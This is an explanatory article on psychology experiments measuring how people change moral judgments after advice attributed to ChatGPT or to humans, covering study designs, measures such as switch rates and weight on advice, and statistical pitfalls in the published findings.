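# How people revise moral decisions when an AI advisor contradicts or validates them

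## What counts as a change of mind, and how is it measured?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models, will offer an opinion on almost any moral question. Since the early 2020s, psychologists have run experiments on how those opinions affect people's moral judgments, including judgments they made before consulting the AI. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count as a change and what they compare it with.

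*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), by Landes, Francis and Everett, includes an everyday case in which someone agrees to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200, then discovers that a buyer online would pay $300. If the person decides to keep the promise, an AI might argue for the online sale because $300 is a fair market price, the extra $100 could go towards education, and the uncle will probably understand. Or it might argue that keeping the promise builds trust worth more than the money. The person then decides again.

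Advice to take the $300 is egoistic because that option serves the person's own interest, while advice to honour the deal is altruistic because that option serves someone else. Either kind can contradict or validate, depending on what the reader has already decided. The argument for selling online contradicts a reader who has decided to keep the promise, but validates one who has decided to sell online. This relation between the advice and the earlier decision is the valence of the advice. It can vary independently of the advice's content type, which is the kind of moral consideration the advice relies on.

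Researchers label the advice by the option it recommends, so the labels can be slightly imprecise when the advice gives mixed reasons. An August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the laptop advice in advance, and its altruistic text includes the claim that the uncle's gratitude will bring the seller more joy than the money would, which is an appeal to self-interest.

The laptop case is an everyday dilemma, an ordinary conflict with modest stakes. Moral psychologists have used sacrificial dilemmas for longer. These ask whether to harm one person in order to save several. In the best-known version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. Utilitarian advice recommends the option with the best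 overall outcome, so it favours pushing him, because one death is better than five. Deontological advice recommends respecting a moral rule or duty even if the overall outcome is worse, so it favours leaving him alone. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Regensburg, used two everyday and two sacrificial dilemmas in a single experiment that included all four types of advice.

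### The judge-advisor tradition

Psychologists studied advice for decades before chatbots could give it. In their standard procedure, the judge-advisor system, a person (the judge) answers a question, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. The answer is usually a number, such as the distance between two cities, and the advisor is usually an anonymous stranger.

Studies of advice mainly find that people discount it. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020. In estimation tasks, people moved on average about a third of the way from their own first estimate to the advisor's. Someone who guesses 300 kilometres and hears 600 would end up near 400. This is usually less accurate than splitting the difference, because averaging two independent guesses tends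 to cancel some of the error in each.

The influential paper *Advice Taking in Decision Making* attributes the discounting of advice to unequal information, because people know their own reasons for an opinion but not the advisor's. Kämmer and colleagues list several other possible explanations. The first answer may act as an anchor. Most experiments give people advice they didn't ask for. People may expect to regret changing their minds if the advice turns out to be bad, or may fear that relying on others makes them look incompetent. People who are surer of their first answer also give advice less weight.

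It is uncertain how much of this research applies to the laptop case. The distance between two cities has a correct value, so researchers can say that people who ignore advice about it are making a mistake. The promise to the uncle has no answer that can be checked in this way, so "discounting" in a moral dilemma only describes how far people move. Discounting has also been explained by people knowing their own reasons but not the advisor's, which fits less well when a chatbot prints its reasons. Kämmer and colleagues also found weaker evidence of discounting when people chose between options than when they estimated quantities, and most moral experiments involve choices. However, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) draws on the same research to argue that people ought to be reluctant to follow a chatbot. The older research therefore provides a procedure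 and measures, but no firm prediction about how people will respond to a chatbot's moral advice.

### Deciding twice or deciding once

In the before-and-after design, people make a moral decision, receive advice, and decide again, as in the judge-advisor procedure. Wolff's participants chose between two options, read two sentences of advice labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or an earlier participant, and then indicated on a slider how likely they were to make the same choice again. The advice recommended one of the two options at random, so among people who had made the same first choice, some were contradicted and others validated, and the two groups should otherwise have been alike.

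In the advice-first design, people decide only once, after reading the advice. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* uses this design. Every participant read the footbridge dilemma and advice for or against pushing the man, in one of eight versions, and then gave a judgment. Researchers can therefore measure influence only by comparing groups. Suppose 60% of people who read altruistic advice about the laptop would keep the promise, compared with 45% of those who read egoistic advice. If people were assigned to the groups at random and the groups are large, the 15-point gap is an effect of the advice.

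That gap has more than one possible explanation. Perhaps 60% would have kept the promise without advice, and only the egoistic advice had an effect. Or perhaps 45% would have kept it without advice, and only the altruistic advice had an effect. Adding a group that reads no advice would show which, but it would still not identify the people whom the advice contradicted, because nobody recorded their decisions before they read it. An advice-first experiment therefore cannot separate those among the 60% who changed their minds from those whose existing view was confirmed.

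A before-and-after experiment can show whether a person changed their answer, but asking for a first answer also changes the situation. In several laboratory studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, people who had not made their own estimate first ended up closer to the advisor's figure than people who had. Recording a first answer seems to make people want to defend it or stay consistent with it. Advice may therefore appear more influential in experiments that present it before asking for any answer, even when the text is identical. A difference in results between the two kinds of experiment need not reflect any difference between the AI systems or the dilemmas.

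The two designs also correspond to different situations outside the laboratory. A person who asks a chatbot what to do about the laptop before forming a view resembles a participant in an advice-first study. Someone who has told the uncle the deal is off and then asks the chatbot whether that was all right is closer to a participant in a before-and-after study.

### Switches, distances and confidence

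The switch rate is the share of people whose second decision differs from their first. Suppose 25% of people switch after contradicting advice, and 8% of a comparable group switch when they answer twice with no advice in between. The advice then accounts for 17 percentage points, and reporting only the 25% would overstate its effect by almost half. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 17-point estimate runs from about 7 to 27 points, so small experiments can easily produce different estimates of the same effect by chance.

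Switch rates miss any movement that stops short of the line between the two options. A scale picks it up. Landes and colleagues asked what should be done about the laptop and gave people a slider that runs from -50 (sell online) to 50 (keep the promise). On such a scale a researcher can calculate the weight on advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice:

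weight on advice = (second answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A person who starts at 30, receives advice to sell online, and ends at 14 has moved 16 points. The full distance from 30 to -50 is 80 points, so the weight on advice is 16/80, or 0.2. The table adds less straightforward cases.

| First answer | Advice points to | Second answer | Movement toward advice | Weight on advice | Switch? |
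|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | -50 | 14 | 16 | 0.20 | No |
| 5 | -50 | -5 | 10 | 0.18 | Yes |
| 30 | -50 | 38 | -8 | -0.10 | No |
| 30 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0.50 | No |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | Undefined | No |

The people in the top two rows gave the advice nearly the same weight, but only the one who started near the middle switched. A high switch rate can mean that the advice was powerful or that many people started near the middle.

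In the third row the advice backfired, so its weight is negative. Judge-advisor researchers have commonly recorded negative weights as zero because they are rare in estimation tasks. Doing the same in studies of moral advice could mislead. If half of a group has a weight of 0.2 and the other half has -0.2, the true average is zero, but recording the negative weights as zero raises it to 0.1, and the advice appears to have influenced a group that did not move on average. Absolute change, the size of a movement regardless of direction, has a similar weakness, since random variation increases it just as persuasion does.

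The denominator also depends on where the researcher places the advice on the scale. An AI that recommends selling the laptop online indicates only a side, not a number as an advisor estimating a distance would, so placing its advice at -50 is an assumption. If the reader took the AI to mean something milder, say -30, the same movement from 30 to 14 would give a weight of about 0.27. Average movement in points doesn't require this assumption and is often the safer figure to compare.

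Validation is harder to measure than contradiction. A person who has chosen to keep a promise and then hears that keeping it is right cannot switch to keeping it. In a two-option choice, researchers can detect the effect of validating advice only if people switch less often than they would without advice. If only 8% switch without advice, that rate cannot fall much further. A two-option choice also doesn't record whether the advice strengthened the person's view.

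A scale can show people becoming firmer in their views, though the last two rows of the table show its limits. Moving ten points toward validating advice gives a weight of 0.5, while moving ten points toward contradicting advice from the same starting position would give 0.125, because the validating advice was closer to that position. For someone already at 50, the weight of validating advice is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Points moved are therefore a better measure for comparing validation with contradiction, although people near the end of the scale have little or no room to become firmer.

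The other remedy is to ask for a confidence rating. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on AI advice about predictions, participants predicted one of two outcomes and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, both before and after the advice. In a moral decision, the same rating would show when validation raises a person's confidence in keeping the promise from 4 to 6, or when contradiction lowers it from 4 to 2, even though the person stands by the decision.

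Measuring a change in certainty requires recording both the first and second decisions on a scale. Wolff recorded the first decision as a plain choice and the second on a slider from 1 to 101, then counted answers from 1 to 50 as one option and from 52 to 101 as the other. This is enough to calculate a switch rate, but it doesn't show where participants started on the scale. A validated participant who finishes at 95 may have become more certain or may have felt that way all along.

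The missing starting point also affects one of Wolff's comparisons, between the final slider positions of people contradicted by egoistic advice and those of people contradicted by altruistic advice. By definition, everyone in the first group had first chosen the altruistic option, and everyone in the second had first chosen the egoistic one. Some of the difference between their final answers was therefore there from the start, and the slider data cannot show how much.

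### Changes that the advice did not cause

People also change their moral answers when nobody advises them. In *how stable are moral judgments* (2022), participants rated the same sacrificial dilemmas in waves six to eight days apart. Between the first two waves, an average of 49% of ratings changed at least slightly, and 14% were revisions, meaning that the participant made a given judgment in one wave but not the other. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), 52 people faced some of the same scenarios many times. They agreed almost perfectly on the easy ones, but on the controversial ones individuals gave a consistent answer between 50% and 100% of the time, and only 5 of the 52 were perfectly stable throughout.

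Some of this instability comes from regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme first answers to be followed by less extreme ones even without any influence. A person whose view of the laptop case usually sits around 25 on the slider might answer 45 in a generous mood. The next answer will probably be lower whatever happens in between. The drop looks like persuasion if the person received contradicting advice, and it hides any strengthening if the advice was validating. Regression therefore inflates the apparent effect of contradiction and shrinks that of validation.

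Random error in people's answers can also make one kind of advice look more persuasive than another. Suppose that 80 of 100 people lean toward keeping the promise and 20 toward selling online, and that each person answers against their own leaning one time in ten. In the first round, 74 people choose to keep the promise and 26 choose to sell. If they all simply answer again, about 9 people in each group will switch, which is 12% of the promise-keepers and 35% of the sellers. If both groups had read contradicting advice that had no effect, altruistic advice would still have appeared to work nearly three times as often as egoistic advice. The difference arises entirely because accidental answers make up a larger share of the minority choice.

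Demand effects, in which participants give the answer they think the researcher wants, are a separate worry. A person who answers a question, reads advice, and then sees the same question again can guess what the experiment is about. Some will change their answer to oblige the researcher, while others may keep it because changing an answer within minutes looks weak. Landes and colleagues tried to disguise the purpose of their before-and-after studies by mixing the key question with five filler dilemmas and telling participants that they were helping to test an experimental system called AdviceAI. Advice-first experiments remove the pressure to be consistent with an earlier answer, but participants can still try to please the researcher.

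The main safeguard against instability and regression is a no-advice group, whose members answer twice under the same conditions without reading a recommendation in between. Figures from other studies cannot replace this group, because the time between answers may differ. After a week people may have forgotten their first answer, but in most advice experiments they answer again within minutes, when the natural switch rate could be much lower than 14%. A no-advice group controls less well for demand effects, because its members have no advice to go along with. Giving them a neutral passage of the same length as the advice at least equalises the reading and the interruption.

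Many experiments on AI moral advice, including the before-and-after experiments by Wolff and by Landes and colleagues, lack a group that receives no advice. They can still compare contradiction with validation among people who gave the same first answer, and random assignment makes that comparison sound. But it shows only the combined effect of the two. Suppose 25% of people switch after contradiction and 4% after validation, a gap of 21 points. If 8% would have switched with no advice, contradiction added 17 points and validation removed 4. If the no-advice rate is unknown, the gap could come entirely from contradiction, entirely from validation, or from both.

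## Do people follow an AI's moral advice as readily as a person's?

Most researchers who study this question give participants the same advice but tell some that it came from an AI and others that it came from a person. If one group follows the advice more often, they must be reacting to its stated source, because nothing else differs.

*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports an early experiment of this kind with the trolley problem. On 14 December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the researchers asked it several times whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five, varying the wording and starting a new conversation each time. ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others, and the researchers kept three answers on each side.

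A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents for an online experiment with an advice-first design. Each person read either the lever or the footbridge dilemma and one of the six answers. Some learned that the answer came from ChatGPT, while others saw the same text attributed to an unspecified "moral advisor". The combinations of two dilemmas, two directions of advice, three wordings and two labels made 24 groups.

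In the footbridge case, 63% of people who read ChatGPT's argument for pushing the man judged it right to push him, compared with 25% of those who read its argument against. When the advice was labelled as a person's, the figures were 72% and 17%, according to the same researchers' follow-up paper, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*. Most people ordinarily reject pushing the man, so the argument for pushing him reversed the majority view. The advice also shifted judgments about the lever by a similar amount under both labels.

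Krügel and colleagues then asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice. 80% said they would, but participants put the figure for others at only 67%. A 38-point gap between two groups can arise if the advice changed as few as 19% of answers on average, which is close to the 20% who admitted a change, so the 80% figure alone doesn't show that people underestimated the influence on them.

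The better evidence on whether participants recognised the advice's influence comes from the judgments they said they would have made alone. If the people swayed by the advice had recognised its influence, these judgments should not have depended on which advice participants had read. But they still leaned toward the advice, and the lean was clearly smaller than in participants' actual judgments only for the footbridge dilemma with the human advisor.

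### The people left out of the trolley results

These results describe fewer than half of the participants. After giving their judgments, participants answered two multiple-choice questions, one about who had advised them and one about which side the advice took. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who answered both correctly and excluded the other 1,084 (59%). They had registered this rule before collecting any data, so they did not choose it to improve the results, but it limits the findings to people who could identify both the adviser and the side the advice took.

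People who skimmed the advice were probably less likely to pass the questions and less likely to change their judgment. The 38-point gap for ChatGPT therefore applies to people who took in what they read. If the advice had no effect on those who failed, the gap among all recruits would be about 16 points.

More seriously, people's memory of the advice may have depended on their own opinion. Someone who thinks it wrong to push the man may later recall, incorrectly, that the advisor thought so too. Suppose 100 people read advice to push him and another 100 read advice not to. In each group 50 people favour pushing, and the advice changes nobody's mind. Suppose also that 60% of people who agree with the advice they read remember it correctly, but only 30% of those who disagree do.

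The exclusion rule then leaves 45 people in each group. In the first group, 30 (67%) favour pushing, compared with 15 (33%) in the second. The advice appears to have shifted judgments by 33 points even though it influenced nobody. Biased memory probably doesn't account for the whole footbridge result, but the published figures cover only the 767, so a smaller distortion is still possible.

The exclusion rule helps the comparison between sources because people who never noticed whether their advice came from ChatGPT cannot react to its source, and including them would make the two labels' effects look more similar than they are. But the rule also removes 59% of the sample, which makes the confidence intervals about one and a half times as wide.

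### The same advice from a philosopher

Other researchers have found an influence after excluding fewer participants. For the first of their three studies, which they did not preregister, Landes and colleagues recruited 202 UK residents and excluded only 13, who had failed an attention check. The remaining 189 read six everyday dilemmas, including the laptop case, with four sentences of advice on each. GPT-4o had written the advice beforehand, and it was credited to ChatGPT-4o for some participants and to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy" for others. Participants saw the advice before giving their own judgment, and each received either only altruistic or only egoistic advice.

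On the 100-point slider, people's answers were about 13 points closer to the self-interested option after egoistic advice than after altruistic advice. Labelling the advice as an AI's or a philosopher's made no detectable difference to this effect. Yet participants rated the philosopher as more reliable, at 57.6 out of 100 against 51.1 for the AI, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic, though not when it was egoistic. If people were adopting a view simply because the advisor held it, the advisor they rated more highly should have had more influence.

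### When the AI and the person disagree

In the third of the dissertation's four studies, Wolff presented two advisors at once, so participants could choose between them. The 361 participants, all fluent in German and with an average age of 29, judged two sacrificial and two everyday dilemmas. For each dilemma, they read two short recommendations, one attributed to an AI and the other to a person whose photograph appeared beside it. ChatGPT had written both in advance, and Wolff assigned the labels at random. Participants then answered on a slider from 0 to 100.

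When the two advisors agreed, their advice clearly affected people's answers. In the sacrificial dilemmas, the average answer was about 24 points closer to the utilitarian option when both advisors recommended it than when both gave deontological advice. The odds of a utilitarian choice were 8.39 times as high, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.09 to 33.76. In the everyday dilemmas, answers were about 26 points closer to the egoistic option when both advisors recommended it than when both gave altruistic advice, and the odds of an egoistic choice were 5.67 times as high.

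Wolff suggests that two agreeing advisors persuade people more than one does. This may be right, but no group in this experiment had a single advisor, so the suggestion relies on a comparison with the dissertation's earlier experiments.

When the human and AI advisors disagreed, participants sided with each about equally often, choosing the AI's side in 51% of the 713 decisions that took a side. The source still mattered in some cases. In the sacrificial dilemmas, participants were less likely to side with the AI when the human advisor was of their own sex or seemed similar to them. Wolff's second study used everyday dilemmas and one advisor at a time. In that study, when a dilemma involved people who were not close to the participant, altruistic advice had more effect if it was labeled as coming from a human rather than an AI.

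### How large a difference could these experiments have missed?

Krügel and colleagues describe the effect of the advice as almost the same under both labels. Wolff predicted no significant difference between conflicting advisors and treats finding none as support for the prediction. But a non-significant result shows only that the data are compatible with no difference, and they may be just as compatible with a large one.

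The table shows how large a difference each experiment could not rule out. The intervals are approximate, calculated from the published percentages, group sizes and test statistics. The first two rows are in percentage points and the others in points on a 100-point slider.

| Experiment | Effect of the advice | Difference between AI and human source | Largest difference within the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
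| Krügel and colleagues, footbridge | 38 (AI), 55 (human) | 17 | 34 |
| *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, footbridge | 48 (AI), 58 (human) | 10 | 19 |
| Landes and colleagues, everyday dilemmas | 13 to 15 | 2 | 13 |
| Wolff, sacrificial dilemmas | 24 (both advisors together) | 2 | 8 |
| Wolff, everyday dilemmas | 26 (both advisors together) | Under 1 | 7 |

In the footbridge dilemma, the original experiment and its follow-up together suggest that people gave somewhat more weight to a human moral advisor than to ChatGPT, although ChatGPT still influenced a great many of them. The 17-point difference in the original experiment narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers ran the follow-up in May 2023 with the same exclusion rule, which 1,269 people passed. Averaged over advice with and without reasons, the difference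 was smaller but in the same direction, with an interval from about 0 to 19 points.

Landes and colleagues found no such tendency in their experiment with everyday dilemmas, but 189 people are too few to rule one out. A difference of 13 points would mean that the advice had twice as much effect under one label as under the other. A similar experiment would need nearly 900 people to reduce the margin of error to 5 points.

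Wolff's estimates are the most precise, partly because each participant judged several dilemmas and saw both advisors each time. Even these estimates are compatible with a real difference between the two advisors' effects. If the effects of two recommendations simply add up, a combined effect of 24 points and a difference of 8 would mean 16 points for one advisor and 8 for the other.

Researchers can test whether two sources are equally influential by deciding in advance how small a difference would be negligible, then checking whether the whole confidence interval lies below it. They can also calculate a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a difference with how well they fit no difference. *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), an experiment on human and robot advisors, gives a Bayes factor of 0.16 for moral trust, meaning that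 the ratings were about six times as likely if people trusted the two equally as if they did not. That result concerns trust, not influence, but the same calculation would suit experiments on ChatGPT.

Participants in these experiments also knew little about the human advisors, who were an unspecified moral advisor, a philosopher identified only by name and degree, and a stranger in a photograph. An AI had written the advice attributed to them as well. The experiments therefore show how people respond to advice they believe a stranger wrote, but not that a chatbot has as much influence as a friend or a parent, who would know the person's circumstances and might have to live with the decision.

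### What people say about AI advisors

When researchers ask people directly, the preference for human advisors is much clearer. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 UK residents judged sacrificial dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the people hiding with it. They then read a recommendation with a one-sentence justification from either a human expert or an AI built to give moral advice.

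Participants trusted the AI less than the human, although utilitarian advice could lower trust in both. They were also less willing to trust the AI on other issues, and said they would blame someone more for following its advice. The lower trust remained after Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the recommendation. Agreeing with the AI on one dilemma also did less to make participants expect agreement on the next than agreeing with the human did.

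Participants gave their own judgment before seeing the recommendation, but the researchers did not ask for it again to see whether it had changed. The study therefore shows how people regard AI advisors but not how far they follow them.

*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), a news summary of a study with 6,896 participants in 12 countries, reports that participants generally trusted human advisors more than AI but still tended to adjust their own judgments toward the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. The study is good evidence that people can be swayed by an advisor they distrust. The summary gives no effect sizes, however, so it does not establish that AI and human advisors sway people equally.

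People's preferences also depend on whether they have seen the advice. Unlike experiments that only swap labels, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice written by GPT-4 with advice written by a person. It used 20 readers' dilemmas that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah had answered in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. GPT-4 wrote its answers in advance, with one of Appiah's replies as a model of style.

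The 642 participants each considered five dilemmas. One group saw no advice and said whether they would prefer to hear from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT, choosing the AI in 27.4% of cases. A second group read the expert's answer and GPT-4's, labeled with their true sources, and chose GPT-4's as the more useful in 46.8% of cases. A third group read the same answers without knowing who wrote them and chose GPT-4's in 53.7% of cases.

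The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% may partly reflect the wording of the question, because the first group chose an advisor and the second chose the more useful text. In four dilemmas, participants favoured the AI less when they saw the advice. Meincke and colleagues note that these dilemmas were less emotional, and that Appiah gave clear instructions while GPT-4 was more abstract.

The last two groups answered the same question about the same texts, so the 7-percentage-point difference is a fair measure of how much the AI label reduces people's preference for the advice. It is far smaller than the reluctance people express before reading any advice. But this experiment, too, measured preferences between pieces of advice, not whether participants changed their minds about the dilemma.

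### Why distrust does not prevent influence

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose among AI advisors, defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Myers and Everett mainly measured trust, while the label experiments measured something closer to reliance. The two can differ because a trust question is about the advisor in general, including its advice on problems it hasn't yet been given, while a dilemma gives the reader a single case and a few sentences of argument to consider.

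Someone can therefore doubt that chatbots are reliable and still think this one's advice about the laptop is good. The ratings that Landes and colleagues collected fit this account. Participants considered the AI a less reliable advisor than the philosopher, but rated the quality of the advice the same whether it was attributed to the AI or the philosopher. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, argue more broadly that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the context.

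The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a comparison in which participants from India had more trust in the capacities of human experts, while those from OECD countries had more trust in the capacities of AI. Yet people in both samples relied on human and AI advice about equally.

Comments from *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, show how people explain agreeing with an advisor they distrust. One participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others gave the machine no credit even when its recommendation matched their own thinking. Participants who followed the recommendation gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

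Those explanations may be accurate, but people may also come up with such reasons afterwards, which is the explanation Krügel and colleagues favour in their follow-up paper. They asked participants to rate the advisor's moral authority and the plausibility of the advice from 0 to 6, then compared the ratings of those who had followed it. When the advice included an argument, these participants rated ChatGPT lower than the human advisor on moral authority (2.79 against 3.19), but they rated the same text as more plausible when it was attributed to ChatGPT (4.31 against 3.79).

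The researchers infer that people find moral dilemmas uncomfortable, accept almost any advice that gets them out of one, and look for a justification afterwards. Since people cannot easily credit a chatbot with moral authority, they credit its argument instead.

Another possible explanation for the ratings is that people followed ChatGPT because they found its argument plausible. Krügel and colleagues consider this unlikely because random assignment should have made the ChatGPT and human-advisor groups alike. But the comparison leaves out everyone who rejected the advice, so the remaining groups may differ despite random assignment. If people need a better argument to follow a chatbot than to follow a moral expert, those who follow the chatbot will be the ones who found its argument convincing. Their plausibility ratings would then be higher even if nobody had rationalised anything.

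## How often do people reverse a decision that the advisor contradicts?

In the fourth study of Wolff's dissertation, people who received contradicting advice reversed their decision 15% of the time (85 of 569 decisions). The rate ranged from 5% to 35%, depending on the dilemma and people's initial choice.

The 356 participants came from the University of Regensburg, had an average age of 29, and took part online, in German, for course credit. The dissertation gives the same average age and the same numbers of men and women for its third study, so these figures may be correct for only one of the two studies. Each participant judged four dilemmas before and after reading advice. Wolff fixed the advice texts beforehand and used the same ones whether they were labeled as coming from ChatGPT or from a human.

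Two of the dilemmas were sacrificial. One was the footbridge case, and in the other, a family of six has camped by mistake on a clan's burial ground, and the clan's leader will have them all killed unless the parent kills the eldest son. The dissertation's charts label this second case "Switch", which suggests the trolley case with a lever, but the printed text is the burial-ground story.

The two everyday dilemmas had lower stakes. In one, the participant finds a 20-euro note near a homeless person who is searching the bins, and can give the money to that person or keep it. In the other, the participant's bicycle has fallen against a car in the dark, and the next day a neighbour complains of a fresh scratch. The altruistic advice was to own up because honesty would build trust, while the egoistic advice was to keep quiet and avoid trouble.

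| Dilemma | First choice | Contradicted decisions | Switched | Switch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | Utilitarian | 31 | 10 | 32% |
| Footbridge | Deontological | 103 | 5 | 5% |
| Burial ground | Utilitarian | 52 | 7 | 13% |
| Burial ground | Deontological | 91 | 12 | 13% |
| Scratched car | Egoistic | 48 | 17 | 35% |
| Scratched car | Altruistic | 97 | 11 | 11% |
| Found money | Egoistic | 57 | 14 | 25% |
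| Found money | Altruistic | 90 | 9 | 10% |

When the advisor contradicted them, participants reversed 17% of their everyday decisions and 12% of their decisions in sacrificial dilemmas. They switched slightly less often when the advice was attributed to ChatGPT (13%) than when it was attributed to a person (17%), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Wolff excluded answers at the exact midpoint of the slider, so these figures leave out anyone who was completely undecided after the advice.

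### Contradiction compared with validation

To compare the two valences, Wolff fitted a logistic mixed-effects model to each type of dilemma. Such a model predicts the log-odds that a person keeps the first decision. It includes a personal term, because someone who switches in one dilemma may be likelier to switch in the next. For the everyday dilemmas the estimates were:

log-odds of staying = 2.65 − 1.51 × contradicted + 0.94 × altruistic + 0.80 × contradicted × altruistic + personal term

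"Contradicted" is 1 if the advice opposed the first choice and 0 if it validated it, and "altruistic" is 1 if the first choice was altruistic. The log-odds of keeping a validated egoistic decision are therefore 2.65, which is a 93% chance. Contradiction lowers the log-odds to 1.14, a 76% chance. For altruistic decisions, the chance is 97% after validation and 95% after contradiction.

These percentages describe a person with an average tendency to switch. The raw rates average over everyone, including those most likely to switch, and are lower. People kept 70% of their egoistic decisions and 89% of their altruistic ones after the advisor contradicted them. Wolff gives raw counts only for contradicted decisions, so the figures for validated decisions are available only as model estimates.

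Among people who had chosen the egoistic option, contradiction cut the odds of keeping that choice to about a fifth of the odds under validation (odds ratio 0.22, 95% interval 0.08 to 0.63). Wolff finds no reliable drop among those who had chosen the altruistic option, but bases this on an odds ratio (1.27) that compares contradicted altruistic decisions with validated egoistic ones. The model's coefficients imply that contradiction roughly halved the odds of keeping an altruistic choice, compared with validation. The drops for egoistic and altruistic choices did not differ significantly (p = .25).

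The model for the sacrificial dilemmas cannot be used to estimate how often people switched. It predicts about a 0.3% chance that a utilitarian switches when the advisor contradicts them, but 17 of 83 (20%) did. The likely cause is quasi-separation, which arises when one group contains almost no switches. The best-fitting coefficients then grow toward infinity, and the predictions no longer match the observed counts. Wolff acknowledges this problem for one very large odds ratio but still describes reversals in these dilemmas as nearly absent, although there were 34. The separation does suggest that people changed very few of the sacrificial decisions that the advisor validated.

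Wolff also argues that people who kept their decision still moved toward the advice on the slider, but the averages cannot show this without starting positions. In the everyday dilemmas, where higher numbers meant a more egoistic answer, contradicted participants finished at an average of about 65 after altruistic advice and about 20 after egoistic advice. Both averages were on the side the group had first chosen.

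### Why utilitarian decisions were less stable

Across the two sacrificial dilemmas combined, people reversed 20% of their utilitarian decisions and 9% of their deontological ones when the advisor contradicted them. Wolff explains this partly through the dual-process theory of moral judgment, which attributes deontological choices to a quick emotional aversion to harm and utilitarian choices to slower reasoning. Further reasoning can change a reasoned conclusion more easily than it can change an aversion.

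Social norms may add to the effect. Most people disapprove of killing one person to save others, so deontological advice gives utilitarians a socially acceptable reason to reconsider. Deontologists who follow utilitarian advice have to endorse something they might be ashamed of. Wolff applies the same idea to the everyday dilemmas, where altruism is the socially acceptable choice.

The counts only partly fit this account. The whole difference comes from the footbridge case, where 10 of just 31 utilitarians switched (a 95% interval from 19% to 50%). The two rates were the same in the burial-ground case. Killing one's own child is surely no less upsetting than pushing a stranger, so an explanation based on aversion should hold there too. Perhaps it doesn't because the son will die whatever the parent does, whereas the man on the footbridge is safe unless somebody pushes him.

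Utilitarian decisions could also be less stable even if both kinds of advice were equally persuasive. Unsure people make up a larger share of those who make the less popular choice, for the same reason that accidental answers do. If the advice leads equal numbers of them to switch in each direction, the smaller utilitarian group will have the higher switch rate.

Wolff's results for sacrificial dilemmas look much like this, with 17 decisions moving away from the utilitarian option and 17 away from the deontological one. The everyday dilemmas weakly support Wolff's account, with 31 switches away from egoism and 20 away from altruism, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six if switching were equally common in both directions. A confidence rating taken before the advice would help settle this by showing whether people who picked the less popular option were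 already less sure of it.

### What helpfulness predicted

Wolff also found that only the perceived helpfulness of contradicting advice predicted whether people switched to follow it. Each extra point on the helpfulness scale multiplied the odds of switching by about 1.04, so a 20-point difference would roughly double them. Scores on a wisdom questionnaire, the importance of morality to a person's self-image, and the advisor's label made no detectable difference.

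Wolff takes this to mean that people change their minds when advice seems useful for the case at hand. But participants rated the advice at the same stage as they gave their second answer, and someone who has just changed their mind has good reason to call the advice helpful. The rating may also reflect agreement. In the everyday dilemmas, participants rated egoistic advice about 21 points less helpful than altruistic advice, although each text was only two sentences long and contained little information. To test whether helpfulness causes switching, a researcher would have to vary it, for example by giving some people a vaguer version of the same recommendation.

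### Advice in one direction, then the other

Wolff's participants read one piece of advice per dilemma, whereas the 62 US military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study published in November 2025, received two opposing pieces. The cadets, whose average age was 19, had spent three months of a military course working with an assistant that gathered intelligence, checked targets and analysed threats. The assistant was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

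At the end of the course, the cadets faced a hypothetical war with five options. Option 1 sacrifices all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about 6 million deaths. Option 5 sacrifices all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about 4 million deaths. The other options divide the deaths between soldiers and civilians. Each cadet chose an option, read the assistant's written recommendation to minimise total deaths, which favours option 5, and chose again. The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths, which favours option 1, and the cadets made a final choice. The researchers had decided the content of both recommendations in advance.

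The researchers call the first recommendation utilitarian and the second deontological. The second label is loose, as they partly concede, because the advice was about who would die and did not appeal to a rule.

After the utilitarian advice, 30 cadets (48%) changed their answer and the median answer rose from 2 to 3, which means a million fewer deaths overall but more civilian deaths. After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again and the median fell back to 2. The robot and human advisors had almost the same initial effect (49% and 48%), but with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a real difference of 25 percentage points.

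Of the 30 cadets who changed their choice after the first recommendation, 16 returned to exactly their original option after the second. Their first change was probably shallow, since one further message could cancel it. If the first recommendation had altered how much weight the cadets gave to total deaths, some of that new weight should have remained after the second. The researchers think some did, and they count the other 14 cadets as having made a lasting change.

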